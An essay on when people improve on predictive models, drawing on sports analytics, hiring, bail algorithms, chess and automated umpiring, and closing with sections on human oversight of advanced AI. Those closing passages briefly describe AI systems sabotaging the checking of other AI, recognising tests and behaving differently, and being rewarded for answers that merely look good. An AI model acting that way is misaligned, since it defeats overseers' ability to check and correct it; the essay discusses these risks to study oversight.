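The economist David Romer used play-by-play records of almost every regular-season game from 1998 to 2000 to estimate what football teams should do on fourth down. His method, dynamic programming, values having the ball at a given point on the field by the situations that tend to follow. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2006) reported that teams departed from the best choice systematically and by far more than chance could explain. Going for it was better on average at midfield with five yards or less to gain, and even on a team's own 10-yard line with three yards or less to gain. Yet teams "almost always kick on fourth down early in the game", Romer wrote in *Strategies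 on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*.

Those coaches were backing their own judgment against the choice that worked better on average, though they were not overruling a computer on the sideline. They were also slow to change. Michael Lewis complained on ESPN in 2006 that football people found it easier to resist Romer's idea than to rethink their own. The league totals in Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) also show that change was slow. The last row of the table comes from Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*.

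| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 46% |
| 2024 | 766 | 57% |
| 2025, before the season ended | 837 | 55% |

Eight years after Romer's paper appeared in a journal, teams were going for it on fourth down no more often than before. Fox Sports dated the increase to 2017, when Philadelphia's aggressive play helped it win a Super Bowl. More coaches seem to have been persuaded by that one title than by Romer's analysis, although a single title is much weaker evidence.

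Since the change, coaches have continued to make striking decisions. In October 2026 Detroit's Dan Campbell went for it on fourth down from his own 24-yard line late in a game, and Smith (2026) reported in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* that Chicago's coach was going for it even more often. Smith (2026) wrote in *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* that by mid-November the coaches of Detroit and New England were the league's two most aggressive.

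A count of attempts doesn't show whether coaches chose the right ones. It includes attempts by teams that were behind late in the game and had nothing to lose. It also doesn't distinguish coaches who misjudged the odds from those who knew them and disliked the risk. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumed that coaches knew the odds and chose well given their attitude to risk, then estimated which attitude best fitted their decisions from 2014 to 2022. On that assumption, coaches became more tolerant of risk over the period, and were more tolerant in the opponents' half of the field than in their own. But the assumption rules out another possible explanation for the change over time, which is that coaches learned the odds.

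Coaches also had information that the early models lacked. Official records round the distance to the nearest yard, so "fourth and one" could mean a few inches or well over a yard. Lopez used tracking data in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (2019) to recover the exact distances. With inches to go, teams went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on 79% of those attempts. At the long end of "fourth and one", they went for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on 55%.

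So some of the apparent timidity was good judgment, because coaches could see the distance to go and the model didn't include it. But that doesn't justify all of their kicks. In the made-up example above, both success rates are well over the required 36%, so kicking is still a mistake, but it lowers the chance of winning by 2.7 percentage points on the long yard and by 6.1 with inches to go. If the required rate were 60%, a coach would be right to kick on the long yard, and a model that used only the average success rate would get some of these decisions wrong. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review of the field, similarly described a near-universal consensus that coaches had been too conservative, but noted that past estimates may have exaggerated by how much.

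Some overrides hardly matter. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) refitted a fourth-down model many times on resampled data to see how stable its advice was. In one case, the model estimated that going for it gave a chance of winning 1.1 percentage points higher than a field goal attempt, but the field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted versions. A coach who kicks there has not made a clear mistake.

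Evidence from player drafts is less direct. Neither Schuckers's hockey formula nor the record of NFL trades shows what a club's own model recommended before people changed its recommendations, and a club that drafts in its model's order has no overrides to study.

### The same information, combined two ways

Psychologists have spent decades comparing mechanical prediction, which combines information by a fixed rule, with expert judgment, mostly in medicine, education and hiring. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, which were the majority, they were roughly level with the experts or worse.

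The gap between formulas and experts was wider when the task was closer to a club's. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) examined 25 samples of workers and students. Formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts did. For example, if experts' judgments had a correlation of 0.30 with later performance, a formula using the same information would reach at least 0.45. Many of the experts knew the jobs and organizations well. The comparison was also fair to them, because the formulas never used information the experts lacked, and Kuncel and colleagues corrected for formulas' tendency to predict better on the data used to fit them than on new data.

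People are good at collecting information but much less good at combining it. Much of the experts' loss comes from changing their weights from one candidate to the next. A recruiter might give extra weight to work history for one applicant and to interview manner for another. Kuncel and colleagues noted that insights beyond a simple weighted sum usually add almost nothing, and that a formula built from an expert's own past judgments regularly beats the expert. The soccer scouts who rated defenders from four scores showed the same inconsistency.

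Scouts can reply that teams employ them to find information that isn't in the file, and that giving the expert and the formula the same file leaves the expert no chance to use it. Testing this requires studying people who could get information the model didn't have and were free to act on it.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers also used résumés and interviews, and could still hire whomever they liked.

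The test helped, with people hired after its introduction staying about 25% longer in jobs that half of all workers leave within about 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should have had better hires.

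The data didn't include job offers, so some of these managers may have hired a yellow applicant because the green ones had turned them down. But some applicants whom managers passed over got jobs at the same place a month or more later, and the greens and yellows among them stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be chance. Managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers either, since the workers with output records were no more productive when their managers made more exceptions.

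Like the scout in the opening example, the managers may still have had real information but spoiled it with bias or misplaced confidence. They also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to find out when they were wrong. Scouts have a similar problem and wait much longer to find out. But a good call-centre worker is presumably easier to describe in a questionnaire than a good shortstop, and Hoffman and colleagues warned that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in complex jobs.

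### Judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured overrides more directly by following 62 bail judges in a large American city through 37,855 cases. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, based on the risk that the person would miss court or commit a new offence. The judges, who also had facts the algorithm didn't use, overrode its recommendation 18% of the time.

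Judges who override the algorithm may disagree with its predictions, or may just want to release more people. To separate these explanations, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 85% of defendants the algorithm rated as lowest risk. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

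On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so combining their judgment with it produced better results than either the algorithm or a typical judge could alone. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

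The good and bad judges had similar years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who were similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable reduction in misconduct. A club could easily make the same mistake by rejecting a short pitcher because another one had just failed.

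Fear of blame also affects when people overrule a model, without necessarily improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A general manager in the last year of a contract is in a fairly similar position.

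These two field studies weaken the scouts' reply but don't refute it. Managers and judges had private information, and most still did harm when they used it. But the judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, while an area scout may have watched a pitcher for three years. Some experts do improve on their models when they are free to adjust them. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that economic forecasters' own adjustments improved their models' forecasts more often than not. They may adjust better than people who wait years to learn whether they were right, or never learn, because they find out within months.

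### When does the pair beat the model?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of results on this question. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or the model alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). So in the typical experiment, the combination improved on human judgment but did not achieve complementarity. The second comparison slightly understates how well the combination did, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two noisy scores, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

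The average conceals a large split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments the same kind of participants used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
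| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one didn't know which of the AI's answers to change. Across the experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation didn't help on average.

If this carries over to scouting, letting scouts overrule the model should be safest with 17-year-olds who have hardly any record, and riskiest with Triple-A hitters, whom the model predicts well. But none of the experiments involved scouts, and their results varied enormously. More than 95% of the experiments used the same arrangement, in which the AI advised and a person made the final decision.

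### Separate forecasts, joined by a formula

Other arrangements have done better. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined managers' forecasts with a statistical model's in five business settings. The combination beat both the manager and the model in every setting. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, and this held on data not used to fit the weights. They also examined a simple rule that gave the model and the manager equal weight.

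As the weighting formula showed, equal weights seriously reduce accuracy when the model is much more accurate than the manager. The part of the scheme worth copying is that nobody decides case by case how much to trust the manager.

A newer and larger medical study supports the same conclusion. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and machines made different mistakes. The doctors never met the patients, so the improvement didn't depend on private information from an examination.

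This resolves most of the apparent conflict. The scout in the opening example had useful information worth 0.4 wins and random error of 0.6, and made the model worse by applying every adjustment in full. A formula would apply only part of each one. The best share is the variance of the information divided by the total variance of the adjustments:

**0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 31%**

Cutting the adjustments to 31% of their size lowers the error from 1.10 to 0.98, slightly below the model's 1.0, even though the scout has learned nothing new. For the consistent but overconfident scout, cutting every adjustment to 40% lowers the error to 0.92, the lowest possible with the available information.

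The formula needs a forecast that the scout made before seeing the model's, because people respond to a recommendation as well as to the facts behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges could blame the recommendation if they were wrong.

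### An override log

A club could test whether its own overrides work at very little cost. Before anyone sees the model's draft list, each scout and executive would file a forecast for every player they have assessed, using the model's units, such as wins over the first six major-league seasons. The club would lock these forecasts before showing the model's. Whenever it departed from the model's order, it would record the player it chose, the player the model ranked higher, the gap between them, who wanted the change, and one main reason from a short list fixed in advance.

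To judge an override, the club would wait some years and then compare the player it took with the one the model would have taken at the same pick. The average draft pick is the wrong benchmark, because overriding the model to take a good player is still a mistake if the model's choice was better. Clubs can make this comparison more easily than courts, because a player whom one club passes over usually signs with another and his career is public, while nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done on release.

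The log might eventually look like this. The numbers are made up, assuming that the difference in value between two such players has a standard deviation of seven wins.

| Main reason for the override | Overrides | Model's player, average wins | Club's player, average wins | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury the model didn't know about | 40 | 1.8 | 4.4 | +2.6 | ±2.2 |
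| Recent change in swing or delivery | 40 | 2.1 | 3.0 | +0.9 | ±2.2 |
| Makeup | 60 | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | ±1.8 |
| Outstanding athlete | 50 | 2.6 | 0.3 | −2.3 | ±2.0 |
| All overrides | 190 | 2.3 | 2.3 | +0.1 | ±1.0 |

This club gains when it overrides the model because of injuries and loses about as much when it does so because a player is athletic, so the bottom row shows almost no overall effect. It should keep making the first kind of override and stop making the second. The overrides in the other two rows could still be either helpful or harmful, so the club might give those opinions a small fixed weight for now and keep recording the results.

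Scoring individual people would be much harder. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. Even sorting overrides by reason is slow, because a club that overrode its model ten times in each draft would need 19 drafts to fill this table.

The locked forecasts would shorten the wait, because a club drafts only about 20 players a year but its scouts assess hundreds. Every player on whom the scout and the model disagreed is a test of what an override would have done. Those players' careers would also provide the error sizes and the correlation that the weighting formula needs. After three years, the club could estimate the results from updated projections, as FanGraphs did with its prospect grades, and replace the estimates with actual wins once those are known.

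## What can people still oversee once the model predicts better?

A club can use a log of its overrides to learn which departures from its model are worth making. As the model takes in more of what scouts know, fewer overrides will be worthwhile, and eventually there may be none for established major leaguers. Overruling forecasts is only one part of oversight, so people would still have to check the model's outputs and how it works, with the power to correct or stop it.

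| Job | What the overseer must know that the model doesn't | How soon errors show | What sport suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking single outputs | A fact about this case, such as a hidden injury | Seconds for an umpire's call, years for a draft pick | People help where the model is weak and often do harm where it is strong |
| Finding systematic faults | What the model fails to measure, and which players that affects | Weeks to years, but sooner than for any one player | Promising, though no club has published a test |
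| Setting goals and limits | What the club or league wants, and what it won't accept | Perhaps never, because a goal can be wrong while every forecast is right | People still do it |
| Answering for the decision | What the model was built to do, how well it was tested and what a mistake would cost | Often after the person has left | Clubs hold people responsible, mostly for results |

When a model predicts better than people do, their ability to check its individual outputs is most directly threatened. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm even with extra facts. Someone who has no extra facts and predicts less well than the model can't reliably tell which of them is wrong when they disagree.

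### Chess, where the machine is far ahead

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. The next year Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers, but a month later, when both could consult one, they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

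That essay also made human-computer teams famous. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to people, computers and any mix of them. Human-computer teams did better than the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and were very good at directing them to the positions that needed a deeper look. The result suggests that people and computers complemented each other, but it was one tournament, and some of the advantage may have come from running several programs rather than from human judgment about chess.

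Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of

**1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))**

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The best programs are probably at least 700 points ahead of the best people, which gives the person less than 0.02 points a game. (The gap is an estimate, because the two rarely play each other on equal terms.) A grandmaster who disagrees with such a program about a move will usually be wrong.

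People probably no longer improve on chess programs' moves, though this hasn't been proved. Any improvement should show in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw, which suggests that people's choices rarely win games. But two almost perfect players would draw anyway, so the draws don't prove that people add nothing. A better test would match a current program against the same program with a person allowed to overrule it, over thousands of games. There seems to be no large public test of this kind.

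People still choose the openings for many games in chess engine tournaments. Organisers use unbalanced openings because the programs would otherwise draw too often.

Chess is a guide to what happens when the machine is much better than the person and the person has no private information. Scouting is still far from that situation. A chess program is given the whole position, while a projection model may have no record of a pitcher's sore elbow.

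### Scouts as quality assurance

A scout who can't predict individual players' performance better than the model may still notice that it is wrong about a whole type of player. In his 2024 Baseball America column, *Teams Cutting MLB Scouts Are Losing Their Hidden Edge*, J.J. Cooper argued that clubs should use their pro scouts as a quality assurance department and let them raise doubts about the models.

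Cooper's example was the changeup, a slower pitch thrown with the motion of a fastball so that the hitter swings too early. Pitch models grade a pitch from measurements such as its speed and movement. According to Cooper, most public models and many private ones do not grade changeups well, so their grades often differ from the scouts'. This is partly because a good changeup deceives the hitter, and deception is hard to measure.

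A disagreement like this can be much more useful for fixing the model than for overriding it. Overriding the model on one pitcher improves one forecast at most, but discovering that it underrates deceptive changeups could improve the forecast for every pitcher who throws one. The scout doesn't need to know how much weight to give deception, because analysts can estimate that once they know what to look for.

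Cooper also gave an example from motor racing. When Formula 1 changed its rules for 2022, several teams built cars that did well in wind tunnels and simulations but bounced badly on the track. Adrian Newey, Red Bull's designer, remembered the same problem from the early 1980s and accepted slightly worse simulated results in return for a suspension that prevented it. Red Bull won the next two championships. Newey was an exceptional designer, and people rarely tell stories about sceptics who were wrong, so this example may not be typical. But his knowledge was useful because he remembered a failure that the simulations left out.

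In racing, the first run on the track settled the argument. When scouts criticise a model's assessment of a changeup, the baseball club has to decide who is wrong, and both the scouts and the analysts who built the model have a stake in the answer.

A disagreement between scouts and a model can be tested sooner when it covers many pitchers than when it concerns only one. Suppose a model predicts that hitters will miss 30% of the time when they swing at one pitcher's changeup, while scouts expect 36%. That difference would reach twice its standard error after about 240 swings, which is roughly a season for a starting pitcher who throws the pitch often. If the scouts name 50 pitchers whose changeups are deceptive in the same way, about five swings against each would be enough, or somewhat more because the pitchers differ. A systematic fault in the model can therefore be detected within weeks,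 provided the scouts say in advance which pitchers it affects.

That would show only whether hitters miss the pitch now. It takes longer to learn whether a minor leaguer's changeup will fool major-league hitters. McDaniel estimates at least four or five years for pitchers at the lowest levels.

Cooper suggested a quicker check on the scouts. They would name players whose value they expected to rise or fall over the next year, and the club would compare those predictions with what happened. If ten scouts made 40 predictions each, the club could detect a small advantage over guessing for the department as a whole, but not for any individual scout. Cooper expected a good staff to be right far more often than wrong, but offered no data.

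The weak point is how the club measures a player's value a year later. If it uses its own valuations, and those come mainly from the model, a scout is counted as right only when the model's estimate has moved towards the scout's. A scout who found a fault in the model that the analysts never fixed would be marked wrong. Published prospect rankings avoid this problem, but they test whether scouts can predict other people's opinions. It would be fairer to agree beforehand on a measure of what happens on the field, such as how often hitters swing and miss, and to have someone from outside both departments record the results.

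### Two rules about who has the last word

Major League Baseball handed some decisions to a machine in 2026, but in July it ended the use of AI on dugout tablets by closing a custom tab in which clubs could open their own programs, as ESPN's *MLB restricts using dugout iPads for AI-assisted in-game strategy* (2026) reported. Morgan Sword, the league's head of baseball operations, had told clubs in a June memo that the tab was producing recommendations on "in-game decisions traditionally made by players and coaches".

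Adam Ottavino, a former pitcher for the New York Mets, said the club had a program costing several hundred thousand dollars that helped choose pitches. The Mets did not comment, and a league committee found that clubs had followed the existing rules. The quoted part of the memo contains no complaint that the software gave bad advice. Sam noted that the ban frustrated some front-office staff, which suggests they thought the advice was good. The league was deciding what kind of contest it wanted, and a more accurate program would not have changed that decision. The ban applies only to the tablets, so a coach can still study a model's advice before the game.

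Under the automated ball-strike system, a machine makes the final call only when a player challenges the umpire. The umpire calls every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately challenge the call, and camera tracking then determines whether the pitch was in the strike zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

Players challenged 10,557 calls in the 2026 regular season, about four a game, and the machine overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Knowing when to challenge seems to be a skill. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81%, while Milwaukee's William Contreras, who challenged more often than any other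 catcher, won 57%.

Players appeal only a few calls and choose the ones they think are wrong, so the 54% isn't the umpires' error rate. Players also miss many wrong calls. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at calls that were wrong by one to three inches when the affected team still had a challenge. Batting teams appealed roughly 19% to 30% of these calls and fielding teams 31% to 65%, depending on the distance. The players had to judge by eye within moments, and their appeals were much more closely related to what they could observe than to the exact position of the pitch.

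Clubs could borrow baseball's limit on failed ball-strike appeals. A scout might get two challenges to the model's draft list each year and lose one whenever the model's choice turned out better. This would encourage scouts to save their objections for the cases they are surest of. But a scout might use up both challenges years before anyone knew whether either was right, whereas a catcher learns the result of an appeal in seconds.

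People also had to define the strike zone for the machine. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces the seven years of trials this took. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone that depends on the batter's stance, but umpires had never enforced exactly that zone. The league settled on a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, with its top and bottom set by the batter's height.

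Korea's top league has used similar technology since 2024 but chose a different strike zone, as *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) describes. For a batter 183 cm tall, the 2026 figures are as follows.

| | Major League Baseball | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the zone | 97.9 cm | 102.0 cm |
| Bottom of the zone | 49.4 cm | 49.5 cm |
| Width | 43.2 cm | 47.2 cm |
| Where the pitch must meet the height limits | Middle of the plate | Middle and back of the plate |

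The same pitch could be a strike in one country and a ball in the other even if the cameras in both worked perfectly, because the two countries define the strike zone differently. Choosing between the zones means deciding how much to help pitchers or hitters, and better tracking can't settle that.

People also had to decide how much to use the machine. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred the challenge system, 38% preferred umpires alone and only 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges and 23% preferred full automation. Wang and colleagues found that the league had weighed technical limits, money, the stability of the game and the skill of deciding when to appeal.

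Clubs also set the goals for their models, and they can set the wrong ones even if every forecast is accurate. Toronto's old overall grade counted running speed, which its general manager didn't care about, so a club using perfect forecasts of that grade would still have picked the wrong players for him.

### How being checked changes people's mistakes

Tennis officials have worked under a similar appeal system since 2006, when tournaments began letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Some tournaments had already used Hawk-Eye to record landing positions before players could appeal. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares officials' original calls with and without the threat of correction, in 698 men's matches.

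The officials made different mistakes with review than without it. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without review, and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 percentage points less often with review.

One likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. It stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Reversing a wrong "in" call during a rally decides the point. Within matches, officials also became more likely to call close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call.

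Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care because a machine would catch their mistakes. The error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the mix of errors changed is also inconclusive. Only 109 of the matches took place without review, and in a comparison limited to tournaments observed both with and without it, the shift was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant.

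Baseball's umpires also seem to have adjusted, calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone in 2026. Lee and colleagues found that, on ordinary fastballs near the edge, umpires wrongly called pitches outside the zone strikes 25% of the time that season, down from an average of 42% over the previous 11. They missed true strikes about 15% of the time, as often as before. This suggests they had mostly changed where they drew the edge of the zone rather than become better at telling balls from strikes, and the new official zone may explain part of the change. After the machine overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust nearby calls for the rest of that game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment in the next game.

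A club that checks its scouts should expect them to adapt to what it checks. If it reviews only the players it drafted, a scout can avoid blame by recommending safe ones, and the review will miss any stars the scout advised against. Reviewing a scout's forecasts for every player he or she assessed would catch both the bad recommendations and the missed stars.

The tennis results also show that an appeal system may leave most mistakes uncorrected, even when the machine used to review calls is almost perfect. Players' challenges corrected 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls within 100 mm of the line.

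### Answering for a decision the model made

In Korean professional baseball, a camera system calls every pitch and sends the call to the umpire through an earpiece. There is little point in blaming the umpire for a wrong call, because only the people who chose the strike zone and maintain the cameras can fix the problem.

A general manager who follows the model's ranking in the draft has much more power than that umpire, but to use it needs to know what the model was built to maximise, how accurate it was on players outside its training data, which types of player it predicts poorly and how much the club would lose if it were wrong. The general manager can know all this without forecasting better than the model.

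Clubs usually judge general managers by wins, which depend on luck and on decisions made years earlier. By the time a draft class has proved itself, the person who chose it may work elsewhere. An owner who wants accountability sooner can judge how the general manager handled the model. If scouts reported in March that the model was rating changeups incorrectly and nobody had looked into it by the June draft, the owner can hold someone responsible that summer, however the drafted players turn out.

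### Complementarity as a goal for overseeing AI

Some AI researchers want to combine human and machine judgment to supervise AI itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the combination could check AI better than either people or AI alone, even after AI surpasses experts in a field. It gives three reasons for keeping people involved. AI may keep some weaknesses that people don't share. People's values change, so someone has to ask them what they want in new situations. And an AI system used to check other AI might deliberately sabotage the checking, a risk that institutions have long experience managing when people do the checking.

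The researchers tested the idea on fact-checking. People and an AI system judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate, and the researchers compared the answers with high-quality human labels.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% |
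| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of usable answers that agreed as its confidence. They gave people the 280 sentences on which that share was 62% or less. The AI was right on about 60.5% of those, and the people's majority vote was right on about 71.3%. A gain of 10.8 points on 15% of the sentences adds about 1.6 points overall, which is the improvement in the table. This complementarity came from dividing the work rather than from letting people overrule the AI at will. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

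People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence accepted its mistakes, while those who saw only search results and quotations did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Scouts who see a player's projection before writing their report face the same temptation to defer to it. Raw video or measurements might help them without giving them a conclusion to defer to.

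In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice and, working individually without help, were right 82.7% of the time. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their answers, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made their answers worse. Dividing the work between people and the AI still beat using the AI alone.

Two follow-up studies by overlapping teams were less successful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, including long documents and detecting deception. People and AI combined scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's stated confidence poorly predicted which items those were.

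*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of them about unsafe or deceptive behavior by AI. A vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always picking the right one when they disagreed would have scored 78.0%.

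None of the methods they tried came close to that. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. They had also selected tasks because they were hard for AI, which should have left people more room to help than usual.

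Still, people's errors correlated less with an AI model's errors (0.41) than two AI models' errors did with each other (0.60). So people may be worth consulting even when a second AI model would score higher, just as a less accurate scout may be if their errors differ from the model's. The raters were recruited online, and experts might do better.

### Where the comparison with advanced AI breaks down

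A projection model only produces a number. It can't sign a player, hide a bad forecast or behave differently when an analyst is testing it. Jain and colleagues worry about systems that could learn to do such things. Cooper suggests looking for patterns in past mistakes, but this works only if past behavior is representative of future behavior, and it might not be if the system could recognise tests.

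The umpires are a closer comparison to AI systems than the models are, because the umpires knew about the checks and changed their behavior. Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of their answers. Shi and colleagues warn that if those judgments are unreliable, training can reward answers that merely look good. This could happen without any intention to deceive.

A baseball club also eventually learns whether its scout was right about a player. It may take six years for a shortstop, but his record will be public and everyone will agree on most of it. People may never get such clear evidence of whether an AI system's advice on a company's strategy or a new law was good. The experiments on AI oversight avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, but those are the questions where people need the least help checking an AI's work.

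Finally, a club survives its bad picks, so it can let scouts overrule the model 190 times, learn which of their reasons were good and do better in the next draft. This approach doesn't work when a mistake can't be undone. A record without disasters also offers little reassurance. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring on each use, there is a better than one in three chance that the first 100 uses will pass without one.

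These differences make advanced AI harder to oversee than a draft model, so the failures in sport are probably a better guide to overseeing it than the successes. If people struggle to improve on a model that doesn't deceive them, and whose mistakes eventually become public, they are unlikely to find it easier without those advantages.

### Where will the overseers come from?

People learn to find a model's faults by doing work that the model may later take over. An area scout who watches thousands of ordinary players learns what an unusual one looks like, and the best area scouts become cross-checkers and directors. Clubs have been cutting cross-checkers and reassigning some area scouts to collect information, so fewer people will get that practice.

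In 2025 the men's tennis tour and Wimbledon replaced line umpires with electronic calling. A match used to need up to nine line umpires as well as the chair umpire. Chair umpires usually started as line umpires, so tennis has kept the senior job but removed much of the traditional route to it.

A club that hires fewer new scouts may not notice the loss for a long time. Suppose one recruit in ten becomes an excellent senior scout after ten years and then stays for another 15. A club that hires three recruits a year will have an average of 3 × 0.1 × 15 = 4.5 excellent senior scouts. If it starts hiring one a year, that average will eventually fall to 1.5. But it won't start to fall for ten years, because the missing recruits would not have been ready before then. By that time, the people who cut hiring will probably have left.

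The fact-checking experiments give some evidence that practice helps. People's unaided accuracy rose by 7.6 points between rounds, though the later group may also have included more people who were good at the task.

Clubs could give recruits practice without preserving every old job. They could show them video and reports on forgotten players from 15 years ago, have them write forecasts, and then reveal how the players' careers turned out. A recruit could get feedback on several hundred players in one winter, far faster than area scouts get it on the job. Recruits would still need to spend time at ballparks, because old files would not teach them how to talk to a pitcher's family or what to look for when the game changes.

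### Independent checkers and false assurance

People are worth keeping as independent checkers even if the model predicts better, as long as they make different mistakes from the model and there is some way to examine both. A group of scouts who watch players before seeing any projection could be worth its cost if it found one serious fault in the model every few years. Clubs that all buy similar data and build similar models might need such a group more than clubs once did, because they would have no other source of independent judgment.

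The opposing argument is that having someone appear to check a model can be worse than having no one check it. An owner who believes scouts review every forecast may not pay for proper tests of the model. If the scouts see the projection first and have ten minutes per player, they will mostly agree with it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

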